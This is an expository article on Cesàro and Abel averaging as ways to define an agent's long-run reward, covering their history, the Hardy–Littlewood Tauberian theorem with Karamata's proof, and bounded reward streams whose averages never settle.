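# Cesàro and Abel averages as definitions of long-run reward

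## How do you average a stream of rewards that never ends?

Cesàro averaging and Abel averaging each assign a single number to an endless list of numbers. Mathematicians developed both in the nineteenth century to make sense of infinite series that have no ordinary sum. Decision theorists, game theorists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards) now use them to define how well an agent does in the long run. The Cesàro average is the value that the average of the first n rewards approaches as n grows. The Abel average uses a weighted average in which later rewards count for less, and is the value this approaches as the weights become more equal.

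### The agent and its rewards

An agent is anything that acts repeatedly and receives a number, the reward, each time it acts. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes this as a repeating cycle in which the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. If the cycles never stop, the agent receives an endless sequence of rewards r_0, r_1, r_2, ..., called its reward stream. The streams considered here are bounded, meaning all the rewards lie between two fixed numbers. If the rewards are random, r_t can stand for the expected reward at step t, so the stream is still a list of ordinary numbers.

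No real agent runs forever, but we treat it as if it does because a finite total needs an end date, and often nobody has one. Hutter points out that how long people are willing to let a system run may itself depend on how well the system does.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can depend on everything that has happened so far, including how many steps have passed. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A stationary policy uses only the current state to choose the action, or the probabilities of the actions, and applies the same rule at every step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the standard versions of these definitions.

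Suppose a van is always either at its depot or at a customer's door. Driving out and delivering earns 1, and driving back earns 0. If the van starts at the depot, the stationary policy "always drive to the other place" produces the reward stream 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on forever.

### Why the sum and the limit both fail

Total reward, the obvious measure, can fail to rank policies when the rewards never end. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step and another earns 2. After n steps their totals are n and 2n. Both grow without bound, so the infinite sums don't distinguish the policies, even though the second does better at every step. Dewanto and Gallagher do not count an infinite total as a value, and they allow no comparison between an infinite total and any other total, finite or infinite.

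The next idea is to use the limit of the rewards themselves. This gives 1 and 2 for the two constant streams, but it fails for the van, whose rewards switch between 1 and 0 forever and so have no limit. It fails in the same way for almost any job with a repeating cycle, such as work and rest or sowing and harvest.

Every bounded sequence has a lower limit and an upper limit, the smallest and largest values that it keeps coming arbitrarily close to. The upper limit is the limit, as k grows, of the least number that no term from step k onwards exceeds. This number never rises as k increases, and it is bounded below, so it converges. The lower limit is defined in the same way, using the greatest number that no term from step k onwards falls below. The sequence 5, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has an upper limit of 1, because the 5 never recurs, and a lower limit of 0. A bounded sequence has an ordinary limit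 exactly when its lower and upper limits are equal.

Neither the upper limit nor the lower limit seems right as the value of the van's stream. The upper limit gives the van the same value as one that delivers at every step, and the lower limit gives it the same value as one that never leaves the depot.

### The two averages

The Cesàro mean of the first n rewards is

C_n = (r_0 + r_1 + ... + r_(n-1)) / n,

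and the Cesàro average of the stream is the limit of C_n as n grows, if that limit exists.

The Abel mean needs a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. In some problems γ describes something real: Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of an interest rate and of a constant chance, 1 - γ, that the process stops at each step. For the purpose of defining a long-run average it is only a dial. The Abel mean is

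A(γ) = (1 - γ) (r_0 + γ r_1 + γ^2 r_2 + γ^3 r_3 + ...),

and the Abel average is the limit of A(γ) as γ approaches 1 from below, again if that limit exists.

The weights 1, γ, γ^2, ... add up to 1/(1 - γ), so multiplying by 1 - γ makes them add up to 1. Without this factor, a constant reward of 1 would have a value of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, and the value would grow to infinity as γ approaches 1, just as the plain sum does. With the factor, a constant stream of 1s has A(γ) = 1 for every γ and a constant stream of 2s has A(γ) = 2, so the stream of 2s ranks higher, a distinction the plain sum could not make. The Cesàro mean gives the same two values.

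Both means can be read as the expected reward at a randomly chosen step. For C_n, the first n steps are equally likely and later steps have probability zero. For A(γ), step t has probability (1 - γ)γ^t, so every step is possible but earlier ones are more likely. Raising γ spreads the probability further out, much as raising n does. The first 14 steps carry about half of the probability at γ = 0.95, the first 69 at γ = 0.99, and the first 693 at γ = 0.999.

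In the van's stream, half of the first n rewards are 1s when n is even, so C_n = 1/2. When n is odd, there is one more 1 than 0, so C_n = (n + 1)/(2n) = 1/2 + 1/(2n). The means run 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, ..., and the excess on the odd steps tends to 0 as n grows, so the Cesàro average is 1/2.

For the Abel mean, only the even-numbered steps contribute, so

A(γ) = (1 - γ)(1 + γ^2 + γ^4 + ...) = (1 - γ)/(1 - γ^2) = 1/(1 + γ).

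The last step uses 1 - γ^2 = (1 - γ)(1 + γ). The resulting expression for the average approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1, so the Abel average is also 1/2.

| n | C_n | γ | A(γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0 | 1.0000 |
| 11 | 0.5455 | 0.9 | 0.5263 |
| 101 | 0.5050 | 0.99 | 0.5025 |
| 1,001 | 0.5005 | 0.999 | 0.5003 |

Taking γ to 1 is essential, as Hutter shows by holding γ fixed on the same alternating rewards. The discounted value is 1/(1 + γ) when measured from a step with reward 1 and γ/(1 + γ) when measured from a step with reward 0. At γ = 0.9 these are about 0.53 and 0.47, and the value alternates between them forever as the agent moves along the stream. The gap is (1 - γ)/(1 + γ), which disappears only as γ goes to 1.

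For a bounded stream, if either average exists, so does the other, and the two are equal. For some bounded streams neither exists, but C_n and A(γ) each still have a lower and an upper limit. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) defines all four limits directly on the sequence.

### Rewards and the terms of a series

Mathematics textbooks define these methods in a way that looks different. *The Cesaro operator* (2022) gives the usual definition, in which a series a_0 + a_1 + a_2 + ... is Cesàro summable to L if the averages of its partial sums approach L. The partial sums are the running totals a_0, a_0 + a_1, a_0 + a_1 + a_2, and so on. Decision theory averages the entries of the list instead of their running totals, so the two procedures usually give different answers for the same numbers.

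| Numbers | Average, if they are rewards | Sum, if they are terms of a series |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1 | infinite |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 1/2 | infinite |
| 1, -1, 1, -1, ... | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, ... | 0 | 1 |

The first row is probably the most likely to mislead. *Introduction to generalised Cesaro convergence I* (2026) gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ... as a standard example of a series that no amount of averaging can evaluate. Its running totals are 1, 2, 3, ..., and their averages also grow without bound. This doesn't affect the average reward of an agent that earns 1 at every step, which is 1.

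Any stream of rewards can be written as the partial sums of a series. The series has terms a_0 = r_0 and a_t = r_t - r_(t-1) for every later t, so adding the terms up to a_t cancels everything except r_t. The textbook's Cesàro sum of this series is therefore the Cesàro average of the stream.

The same translation works for Abel's method, though less obviously. The textbook's Abel sum is the limit of a_0 + a_1 γ + a_2 γ^2 + ... as γ approaches 1, with no factor of 1 - γ. Substituting the differences gives a sum in which each reward r_t appears twice, in a_t with weight γ^t and in a_(t+1) with weight -γ^(t+1). Its total weight is γ^t - γ^(t+1), or (1 - γ)γ^t, which is also its weight in A(γ). So the factor 1 - γ in the Abel mean, which looked like a matter of scale in the definition, comes from taking differences.

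The best-known example is Grandi's series, 1 - 1 + 1 - 1 + ..., named after the Italian mathematician Guido Grandi. Its running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., the same sequence as the van's rewards. So saying that Grandi's series sums to 1/2 is the same as saying that the van averages half a delivery per step.

If the rewards are 1, -1, 1, -1, ..., the agent alternately gains a coin and gives it back. Its average reward is 0. The 1/2 is the average number of coins it holds, which alternates between one and zero.

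Averaging what is in the purse also answers an old objection. In the late eighteenth century, Jean-Charles Callet noticed that (1 + x)/(1 + x + x^2) expands into 1 - x^2 + x^3 - x^5 + .... At x = 1 this appears to become Grandi's series, but the fraction equals 2/3. Joseph-Louis Lagrange replied that the missing powers of x should stay in the series as zeros, giving 1 + 0 - 1 + 1 + 0 - 1 + .... The running totals are then 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ..., which average 2/3 because the agent holds its coin for two steps out of every three. The zeros don't change the running total, but each one takes up a step, so they change the average.

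### Where the methods came from

Tucciarone's *Development of the Theory of Summable Divergent Series from 1880 to 1925* recounts the first arguments about Grandi's series, which contain early forms of both methods. In a book of 1703, Grandi set x = 1 in the expansion 1/(1 + x) = 1 - x + x^2 - x^3 + ... and obtained 1 - 1 + 1 - 1 + ... = 1/2. The Abel method uses the same expansion but takes the limit as x approaches 1. Gottfried Leibniz came close to the Cesàro method when he reasoned that the running totals 1 and 0 occur equally often, so the most probable sum is their mean.

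Neither man had a definition of such a sum. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published one for series whose partial sums approach a limit, along with a theorem that if a sequence approaches L, the averages of its first n terms also approach L. This is because every term from some step onwards is within a tiny distance of L, and the finitely many earlier terms make up a shrinking share of the average as n grows. So if a sequence of rewards has an ordinary limit, its Cesàro averages approach the same limit.

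Niels Henrik Abel proved the matching result for weighted sums in 1826. If a series converges, then as γ approaches 1, the sum of its terms multiplied by 1, γ, γ^2, ... approaches the sum of the series. For rewards, this means that if r_t approaches L, so does A(γ). Abel's name is now on a method for summing divergent series, although he insisted in *Untersuchungen über die Reihe*, the paper that contains the theorem, that "a divergent series has no sum". In a letter of the same year he called such series, in Tucciarone's translation, "the work of the devil". Siméon Denis Poisson saw that the limit of the weighted sums can exist even when the series diverges, and proposed using it as the sum.

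Little more happened for some fifty years. Tucciarone attributes much of this to Cauchy and Abel's disapproval of divergent series. Moore (1931), in *Types of Series and Types of Summability*, thinks that historians exaggerate their influence, and that mathematicians had to understand convergent series reasonably well before they could treat divergent ones with any rigour.

Georg Frobenius linked the two methods in 1880. In a three-page article, *Ueber die Leibnitzsche Reihe*, he proved that whenever the averages of the partial sums approach a number, Abel's limit exists and is the same number. Lagrange had shown this in 1799 for certain repeating patterns. Frobenius's theorem explained why Grandi and Leibniz had both arrived at 1/2. In 1882 Otto Hölder extended it to series that need several rounds of averaging before they converge.

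Ernesto Cesàro came to averages differently, through the multiplication of series. If you multiply two convergent series term by term and collect the products in the standard way, the resulting series may oscillate without converging. In 1890 Cesàro showed that the averages of its partial sums still approach the product of the two original sums. His six-page paper uses only the simplest analysis, as Moore remarks, but an enormous literature grew out of it.

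Historians do not fully agree on who first defined a sum in this way. Tucciarone presents Hölder's repeated averages as a definition. Ferraro (1999), in *The first modern definition of the sum of a divergent series*, argues that this misreads a theorem of Hölder's and that Cesàro gave the first modern definition, after an older and looser one by Leonhard Euler in the mid-eighteenth century. Cesàro recognized that his definition was a convention, and in a passage that Moore reproduces, he asks whether convergent series do not also enter calculations by convention.

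According to Dewanto and Gallagher's history, Ronald Howard took up the average reward in 1960 because the total may be infinite, and David Blackwell approached the same difficulty in 1962 through discounted totals with the discount factor γ close to 1. Each was choosing a convention for what "doing well forever" means, and the existence of the limit isn't enough to justify such a choice.

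## When do the Cesàro and Abel averages give the same number?

For any single bounded stream, if either the Cesàro means or the Abel means converge, both do, and to the same limit. It is easy to prove that Cesàro convergence implies Abel convergence, because every Abel mean is a weighted average of Cesàro means. The converse had no proof until 1914, and it fails for some unbounded streams.

### The Abel mean as a mixture of Cesàro means

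Let S_n be the total of the first n rewards, so that S_n = n C_n and S_0 = 0. Each reward is the difference between two successive totals, r_t = S_(t+1) - S_t. Putting these differences into the Abel mean gives

A(γ) = (1 - γ) [(S_1 - S_0) + γ (S_2 - S_1) + γ^2 (S_3 - S_2) + ...].

For n ≥ 1, the total S_n appears twice, once with weight γ^(n-1) and once with weight -γ^n. These combine to (1 - γ)γ^(n-1), which supplies a second factor of 1 - γ:

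A(γ) = (1 - γ)^2 (S_1 + γ S_2 + γ^2 S_3 + ...)

= (1 - γ)^2 (C_1 + 2γ C_2 + 3γ^2 C_3 + ...).

Regrouping the terms is valid here because the totals of a bounded stream grow at most linearly in n, while γ^n shrinks exponentially. In *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, Nakamura (2026) derives the identity the same way for streams whose entries are the well-being of successive generations.

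In this mixture C_n has weight w_n = n(1 - γ)^2 γ^(n-1). The weights are all positive and add up to 1. We can check the sum with the constant stream of 1s. Its Abel mean and all its Cesàro means equal 1, so the identity reduces to 1 = w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + ....

You can also see the mixture without any algebra. Suppose someone tosses a coin at every step, starting at step 0, and it lands heads with probability 1 - γ. The first head comes at step t with probability (1 - γ)γ^t, so A(γ) is the expected reward at the step of the first head. The second head comes at step n with probability n(1 - γ)^2 γ^(n-1), because the first head can come at any of the n earlier steps and the other n - 1 tosses are tails. Those n steps are equally likely, so if the second head comes at step n, the expected reward at the first head is the plain average of the first n rewards, C_n.

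Raising γ moves the weight towards longer averages. The ratio of w_(n+1) to w_n is γ(n + 1)/n, so w_(n+1) is larger than w_n when n is below γ/(1 - γ) and smaller when n is above it. At γ = 0.9 that threshold is 9, so w_9 and w_10 tie for the largest weight. At γ = 0.99, w_99 and w_100 tie.

| γ | Largest weight at n = | Size of that weight | Mean value of n | Total weight on C_1 to C_10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
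| 0.9 | 9 and 10 | 0.0387 | 19 | 0.3026 |
| 0.99 | 99 and 100 | 0.0037 | 199 | 0.0052 |
| 0.999 | 999 and 1,000 | 0.0004 | 1,999 | 0.00005 |

The last column shows that the early averages lose their influence as γ approaches 1. Each w_n is at most n(1 - γ)^2, so the first m weights add up to at most (1 - γ)^2 m(m + 1)/2, which goes to 0 for any fixed m.

The van makes a convenient test. Its Cesàro means exceed 1/2 only at odd n, by 1/(2n). When we multiply this excess by w_n, the n cancels, and the odd terms together add

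(1/2)(1 - γ)^2 (1 + γ^2 + γ^4 + ...) = (1 - γ)/(2(1 + γ)).

Adding this to 1/2 gives 1/(1 + γ), the value that the direct calculation gave.

The same cancellation gives an error bound. If C_n is within K/n of some number L for every n, then A(γ) is within K(1 - γ) of L. Every stream that repeats a fixed cycle meets this condition, because complete cycles average exactly L and only the unfinished one causes an error. For the van, K is 1/2, so A(0.99) is within 0.005 of 1/2, and the true difference is about 0.0025.

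### From plain averages to discounted ones

Let L now be the lower limit of C_n, and pick any small ε. Beyond some point m, every C_n is above L - ε. The averages C_1 to C_m may be far lower than that, but their total weight in A(γ) goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, and everything else in the mixture is above L - ε. So the lower limit of A(γ) is at least L - ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the lower limit of A(γ) is at least L. Reversing the sign of every reward turns this into the matching result for upper limits, and the two results together give a chain:

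lower limit of C_n ≤ lower limit of A(γ) ≤ upper limit of A(γ) ≤ upper limit of C_n.

For example, suppose all rewards are between 0 and 1 and every Cesàro mean after the tenth is within 0.01 of 1/2. Each of the first ten means can differ from 1/2 by at most 1/2. At γ = 0.9, those ten means have about 30% of the weight in A(γ), so we can only be sure that A(γ) is within about 0.16 of 1/2. At γ = 0.99, they have half a percent of the weight, and A(γ) must be within about 0.013 of 1/2.

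So in the long run, discounted averages never vary more widely than plain ones, and they can vary less because the inequalities can be strict. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008) gives the same chain of inequalities as a link between payoffs averaged over n stages and discounted payoffs, using the game theorists' notation λ = 1 - γ.

The chain implies Frobenius's theorem that whenever the Cesàro average exists, the Abel average also exists and equals it. If C_n approaches a limit L, both ends of the chain equal L, and so do the two Abel limits between them. Hardy (1906), in *Some Theorems Connected with Abel's Theorem on the Continuity of Power Series*, treats the result as the counterpart of Abel's theorem for series that converge only after averaging.

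Hardy's main theorem in that paper allows other functions in place of the powers of γ. For rewards, the condition is that the weights are positive and never rise with delay. As before, any such weighting is a mixture of plain averages. If the reward at step t has weight u_t, then C_n has weight n(u_(n-1) - u_n), which is negative only if the weight rises at step n. So the easy direction holds without exponential discounting, as long as later rewards never count for more than earlier ones and the weight on any fixed stretch of early averages vanishes in the limit.

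### Why the converse is harder

Suppose instead that we know the Abel average exists and equals L. The chain then implies only that L lies between the lower and upper limits of C_n. This doesn't show that C_n converges, because an average can converge while the numbers being averaged keep oscillating, as happens with the van's rewards.

Alfred Tauber proved the first partial converse in 1897, and mathematicians now call such results Tauberian. Siu's lecture notes *Tauberian Theorems* (2013) give the original theorem for series. For a reward stream, the condition is that the change from one reward to the next, multiplied by the step number t, goes to 0. If this holds and the Abel average exists, the rewards themselves converge to the Abel average. In 1911 John Edensor Littlewood showed that the product only needs to stay bounded. Neither theorem applies to the van, whose rewards change by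 1 at every step and never converge.

In 1914, Hardy and Littlewood proved the converse needed for long-run averages. If the rewards are bounded below or bounded above, and the Abel average exists, then the Cesàro average also exists and equals it. They assume nothing about how smoothly the rewards change, but their conclusion is weaker than Tauber's because only the averages have to converge, while the rewards may keep oscillating.

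*Hardy Littlewood theorem*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, states the theorem for sums rather than averages. If the coefficients r_t are non-negative and r_0 + r_1 γ + r_2 γ^2 + ... grows like 1/(1 - γ) as γ approaches 1, then the total of the first n coefficients grows like n. If we multiply the discounted sum by 1 - γ and divide the total by n, this becomes the theorem about averages, in the case where the average is 1.

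It's worth asking why a bound on the rewards should help at all. One more reward changes the average by

C_(n+1) - C_n = (r_n - C_n)/(n + 1),

so if every reward is between 0 and 1, the average moves by at most 1/(n + 1). An agent that has averaged 0.4 over a million steps needs at least another half a million steps to bring its average up to 0.6, even if it earns 1 at every one of them. The swings of C_n therefore have to get longer in proportion to n. The weights in A(γ) also spread over a range proportional to the typical n, and it seems plausible that averaging over such a range would shrink these slow swings without removing them entirely. That is only a heuristic, and proving that the swings can't cancel is the hard part.

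### Karamata's proof

Jovan Karamata published a two-page proof, much simpler than the original, in *Über die Hardy-Littlewoodsche Umkehrung des Abelschen Stetigkeitsastzes* (1930). According to *On Littlewood's proof of the prime number theorem* (2019), the only advanced tool it uses is Weierstrass's approximation theorem, which states that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as we like. Siu gives the proof in full, as does Bell (2017) in *Tauber's theorem and Karamata's proof of the Hardy-Littlewood tauberian theorem*.

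Karamata combines Abel means at several discount factors so that their decaying weights together closely approximate the equal weights of a plain average.

We can assume that no reward is negative. If the rewards never fall below -c, adding c to each makes them all non-negative and raises both averages by c. If they are bounded above instead, we reverse their signs first. Let L be the Abel average.

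Start with powers. When γ approaches 1, so does γ^(k+1) for any fixed k, and therefore A(γ^(k+1)) also approaches L. Written out, with the sum running over all t from 0,

A(γ^(k+1)) = (1 - γ^(k+1)) Σ γ^t (γ^t)^k r_t.

The factor 1 - γ^(k+1) equals (1 - γ)(1 + γ + ... + γ^k), and the second bracket approaches k + 1. Dividing by that bracket, we find that

(1 - γ) Σ γ^t (γ^t)^k r_t approaches L/(k + 1).

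The number 1/(k + 1) is the area under the curve u^k between u = 0 and u = 1.

Next come polynomials, which are just sums of multiples of powers. Multiplying the last result by a coefficient for each k and adding up shows that, for any polynomial P,

(1 - γ) Σ γ^t P(γ^t) r_t approaches L times the area under P between 0 and 1.

Let the cut-off function g(u) be 1/u when u is between 1/e and 1, and 0 when u is smaller than 1/e. The area under g is ln 1 − ln(1/e) = 1. If we replace P with g, each reward r_t has weight γ^t g(γ^t), which is 1 as long as γ^t is at least 1/e, and 0 from then on. Now let γ = e^(-1/N) for a whole number N. Then γ^t = e^(-t/N), which is at least 1/e exactly when t ≤ N, so the sum is the undiscounted total r_0 + r_1 + ... + r_N.

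This total is (N + 1)C_(N+1). As N grows, (1 - γ)(N + 1) approaches 1, so (1 - γ) times the total has the same limit as C_(N+1). If the rule for polynomials also holds for g, that limit is L times 1, and the theorem follows.

But g is not a polynomial, and it jumps at u = 1/e. Karamata gets round this by trapping it between two polynomials, p below and q above, whose areas are both within ε of 1. Bell constructs them by replacing the jump with a steep straight line, which leaves a continuous function, and then applying Weierstrass's theorem. Since no reward is negative,

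Σ γ^t p(γ^t) r_t ≤ Σ γ^t g(γ^t) r_t ≤ Σ γ^t q(γ^t) r_t.

After multiplication by 1 - γ, the outer sums approach L times the areas under p and q, and both products are within Lε of L. The lower and upper limits of the middle sum are therefore within Lε of L. Since ε was arbitrary, the middle sum converges to L, and so does the Cesàro mean.

We need the bound on the rewards only in that last display. Multiplying p ≤ g ≤ q by a negative reward reverses the inequalities, so if some rewards are positive and others negative, the sums may come in any order. We avoid this by adding a constant that makes every reward nonnegative, which is possible only if the rewards are bounded below.

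A bound on one side is sufficient, and a famous application is the prime number theorem. Suppose the reward at step n is the natural logarithm of p when n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. These rewards are never negative but have no upper bound. By Hardy and Littlewood's theorem, if their Abel average is 1, their Cesàro average is also 1. That the Cesàro average is 1 is one form of the prime number theorem, by which the number of primes up to n is roughly n divided by the natural logarithm of n. *On Littlewood's proof of the prime number theorem* divides most proofs of the theorem in this way, into a Tauberian part and an analytical part.

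### An unbounded stream for which it fails

Take the rewards 1, -2, 3, -4, .... They have no bound in either direction. Differentiating 1/(1 + γ) = 1 - γ + γ^2 - γ^3 + ... and changing the sign gives

1 - 2γ + 3γ^2 - 4γ^3 + ... = 1/(1 + γ)^2,

so A(γ) = (1 - γ)/(1 + γ)^2. As γ approaches 1 the numerator goes to 0 and the denominator to 4, and the Abel average is 0.

The running totals are 1, -1, 2, -2, 3, -3, and so on. After an even number of steps the total is -n/2, so C_n is exactly -1/2. After an odd number it is (n + 1)/2, so C_n is 1/2 + 1/(2n), which tends to 1/2. The Cesàro average doesn't exist because these two limits differ.

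| γ | A(γ) | n | C_n | C_(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0277 | 10 | -0.5000 | 0.5455 |
| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 100 | -0.5000 | 0.5050 |
| 0.999 | 0.0003 | 1,000 | -0.5000 | 0.5005 |

The mixture identity explains the discrepancy. When γ is close to 1, neighbouring Cesàro means have almost equal weights, so a mean near 1/2 and the next one near -1/2 nearly cancel. A bounded stream can't alternate this rapidly at large n, because each new reward changes its average by an ever smaller amount. Here the rewards grow as fast as n, so each one is large enough to move the average across zero. The four-term chain still holds, since 0 lies between -1/2 and 1/2, and only the converse fails.

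For an agent with these rewards, the choice of convention matters. The average reward after any number of steps is either near 1/2 or equal to -1/2, and never near 0.

Hardy and Littlewood's condition is sufficient for the two averages to agree, but not necessary. The stream 1, -√2, √3, -√4, ... is also unbounded in both directions, but its total after n steps is at most √n in absolute value. C_n is therefore within 1/√n of 0, and both averages are 0.

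### What this means for an agent

A fixed policy and starting state determine a sequence of expected rewards. If the sequence is bounded, its Cesàro average over a growing horizon and its Abel average as the discount factor approaches 1 define the same objective for that policy.

This lets researchers work with whichever form is easier. Bishop and colleagues remark that proving that an optimal stationary policy exists is generally harder for average costs than for discounted ones, and that researchers therefore often approximate the average with a discounted cost at γ close to 1. Designers of learning programs do the same. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) replaces an average-reward problem with a discounted one at a carefully chosen γ, and uses a separate lemma to bound the gap between the best average reward and the best normalised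 discounted reward.

A separate lemma is necessary because the equivalence is about limits and doesn't give a single γ that is close enough to 1 for every stream. If an agent earns nothing for a million steps and 1 at every step after that, both of its averages are 1. Its Abel mean at a fixed γ is γ^1,000,000, which is practically 0 at γ = 0.999 and about 0.37 at γ = 0.999999. For any γ below 1 chosen in advance, a long enough wait would bring the Abel mean close to 0 while both averages stayed at 1.

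With one fixed stream, this causes no problem because γ eventually gets close enough to 1. But an agent that can choose among infinitely many streams may prefer a different one at each γ and at each horizon, and the limits of its best achievable Abel and Cesàro averages can then differ. *Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control* (Shvartsman, 2020) gives an example.

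## What can be done when the averages themselves never settle?

Some bounded streams have neither a Cesàro nor an Abel average, because their plain averages keep rising and falling by a fixed amount. This requires good and bad periods that keep getting longer. Other methods can still assign such a stream a value or a range of values, but two methods can rank the same streams differently.

### Blocks that double in length

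The doubling-block stream has one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. If we count steps from 1, the reward is 1 exactly when the step number has an odd number of binary digits. *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ* (2024) uses these step numbers as an example of a set with no well-defined density among the natural numbers.

At the end of the block of 4^j ones, the total reward is 1 + 4 + ... + 4^j = (4^(j+1) - 1)/3, and n is 2·4^j - 1. Dividing gives

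C_n = 2/3 + 1/(3n).

The next block adds 2·4^j zeros. This brings n to 4^(j+1) - 1 and leaves the total unchanged, so C_n is exactly 1/3. The average rises throughout each block of 1s and falls throughout each block of 0s, so its lower limit is 1/3 and its upper limit is 2/3.

Hutter shows that if a stream alternates blocks of 1s and 0s, and each block is q times as long as the one before, the average has lower limit 1/(1 + q) and upper limit q/(1 + q). With q = 10, it swings between 1/11 and 10/11. Growing blocks aren't enough to keep the average from settling, because if their lengths are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the ratio of neighbouring lengths tends to 1 and the average settles at 1/2. Jordan, Naudot and Young (2008), in *Higher Order Birkhoff Averages*, prove that whenever a bounded stream has no average, the times at which C_n comes close to its upper and lower limits in turn grow at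 least exponentially.

Occasional checks can easily miss a swing as slow as the doubling-block stream's. Its average is exactly 1/3 after 3, 15, 63 and 255 steps, and its averages over the separate periods from steps 1 to 3, 4 to 15 and 16 to 63 are also exactly 1/3. *A Characterization of Cesaro Convergence* (2020) gives a reliable test. A bounded stream has Cesàro average L exactly when, for every α above 1, its averages over the periods from α^k to α^(k+1) approach L as k grows. The doubling-block stream passes at α = 4 but fails at α = 2, where the period averages alternate between 1 and 0, so it has no Cesàro average.

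### The discounted average of the same stream

A block of 1s that starts at step a and ends just before step b contributes (1 - γ)(γ^a + ... + γ^(b-1)) = γ^a - γ^b to the Abel mean. Counting from step 0 again, the blocks of 1s start at steps 0, 3, 15, ... and end just before steps 1, 7, 31, .... The Abel mean is therefore

A(γ) = 1 - γ + γ^3 - γ^7 + γ^15 - γ^31 + ....

Multiplying A(γ) by γ gives f(γ) = γ - γ^2 + γ^4 - γ^8 + ..., a series that Hardy studied in 1907. The two functions have the same lower and upper limits as γ approaches 1, because they differ only by a factor of γ.

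We already know that A(γ) can't converge, because by Hardy and Littlewood's theorem C_n would then converge too. *Solution to puzzle 141* also gives a short direct proof. The series satisfies f(x) = x - f(x^2), so a limit L would satisfy L = 1 - L, and L would be 1/2. Applying this identity twice gives f(x) = x - x^2 + f(x^4), which is larger than f(x^4). So if we start at some x and keep taking fourth roots, f increases at every step while x approaches 1. At x = 4095/4096, f is above 0.50007, so it exceeds 0.50007 at points arbitrarily close to 1 and can't converge to 1/2.

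Keating and Reade (2000), in *Summability of Alternating Gap Series*, calculate the size of the swing. They use the Poisson summation formula to rewrite f as the sum of 1/2, a series of waves, and a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1. The largest wave has amplitude 0.00275, and the others add up to about a billionth. The Abel mean therefore eventually swings between about 0.4973 and 0.5027, a range about one-sixtieth as wide as that of the Cesàro mean. It completes a full swing each time 1 - γ shrinks to about a quarter of its previous value.

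The table gives some successive turning points of the two means.

| n | C_n | 1/(1 - γ) | A(γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 0.6693 | 733 | 0.5030 |
| 255 | 0.3333 | 1,467 | 0.4974 |
| 511 | 0.6673 | 2,933 | 0.5028 |
| 1,023 | 0.3333 | 5,867 | 0.4973 |

A(γ) swings so little because it is a weighted average of Cesàro means of very different lengths. When γ is close to 1, the middle 90% of the weight is on lengths from about 0.36/(1 - γ) to 4.7/(1 - γ), a factor of 13. The Cesàro mean completes a full swing each time its length quadruples, so this range covers nearly two full swings, and their highs and lows almost cancel.

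The average reward over an actual run may be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, however long the run, but the Abel mean is 0.4991, 0.5006 and 0.5021 at γ = 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. A designer who saw these Abel means would probably conclude, wrongly, that the long-run average was 1/2.

### Four ways for the limits to differ

The doubling-block stream has four different limits, two for each method. Bishop and colleagues classify the other possibilities. The Abel limits always lie between the Cesàro limits, and for a bounded stream the two Abel limits are equal only if all four limits are equal. When the Abel limits differ, the lower one can equal or exceed the lower Cesàro limit, and the upper one can equal or fall below the upper Cesàro limit. Bounded streams exist for all four combinations.

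| Stream | Lower Cesàro | Lower Abel | Upper Abel | Upper Cesàro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling blocks | 1/3 | 0.497 | 0.503 | 2/3 |
| Alternating factorial blocks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1s with factorial gaps | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with 0s and 1s exchanged | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The rewards come in alternating blocks of 0s and 1s with lengths 1!, 2!, 3!, and so on, starting with one 0, two 1s, six 0s and twenty-four 1s. Later blocks are far longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the average at the end of each is close to that block's reward. These averages approach 0 and 1 slowly. After the block of 9! zeros, at step 409,113, the average is still about 0.10, and after the next block it is about 0.91.

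The Abel mean also reaches 0 and 1 in the limit, because a single block can carry almost all of its weight. A(γ) is the expected reward at a random step, and that step falls in a block from L to M with probability γ^L - γ^M. If M is much larger than L, we can choose γ so that 1/(1 - γ) is much larger than L but much smaller than M. Then γ^L is close to 1 and γ^M is close to 0, so the block has nearly all the weight. Bishop and colleagues use calculus to find the γ that gives each block the most weight, and show that this weight tends to 1 as M/L grows.

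With doubling blocks, no block has much more than a quarter of the weight when γ is close to 1. M is only about twice L, so a block's weight is roughly x - x^2 with x = γ^L, which is never more than 1/4.

The same 1/4 explains the third row of the table. Here the reward is 0 from step k! up to but not including step 2·k!, for each k, and 1 at all other steps. Just before a long gap of zeros begins, the average is nearly 1, because the earlier gaps are tiny compared with k!. The gap then doubles the number of steps without adding any reward, so the average falls to about 1/2. The Abel mean falls only to 3/4, because its weights fade gradually and don't drop to zero at the end of the gap.

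For such a stream, discounting approximates the average if we define the average by the upper limit, but not if we define it by the lower limit. This is because only the upper limits of the Cesàro and Abel averages are equal.

### Lower limits, upper limits and intervals

The simplest repair is to use the lower or upper limit of the averages as the stream's value. If the lower limit is v, then for any ε > 0, the average reward over every sufficiently long run is above v - ε. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* accordingly uses the lower limit to define the payoff that a decision maker can guarantee.

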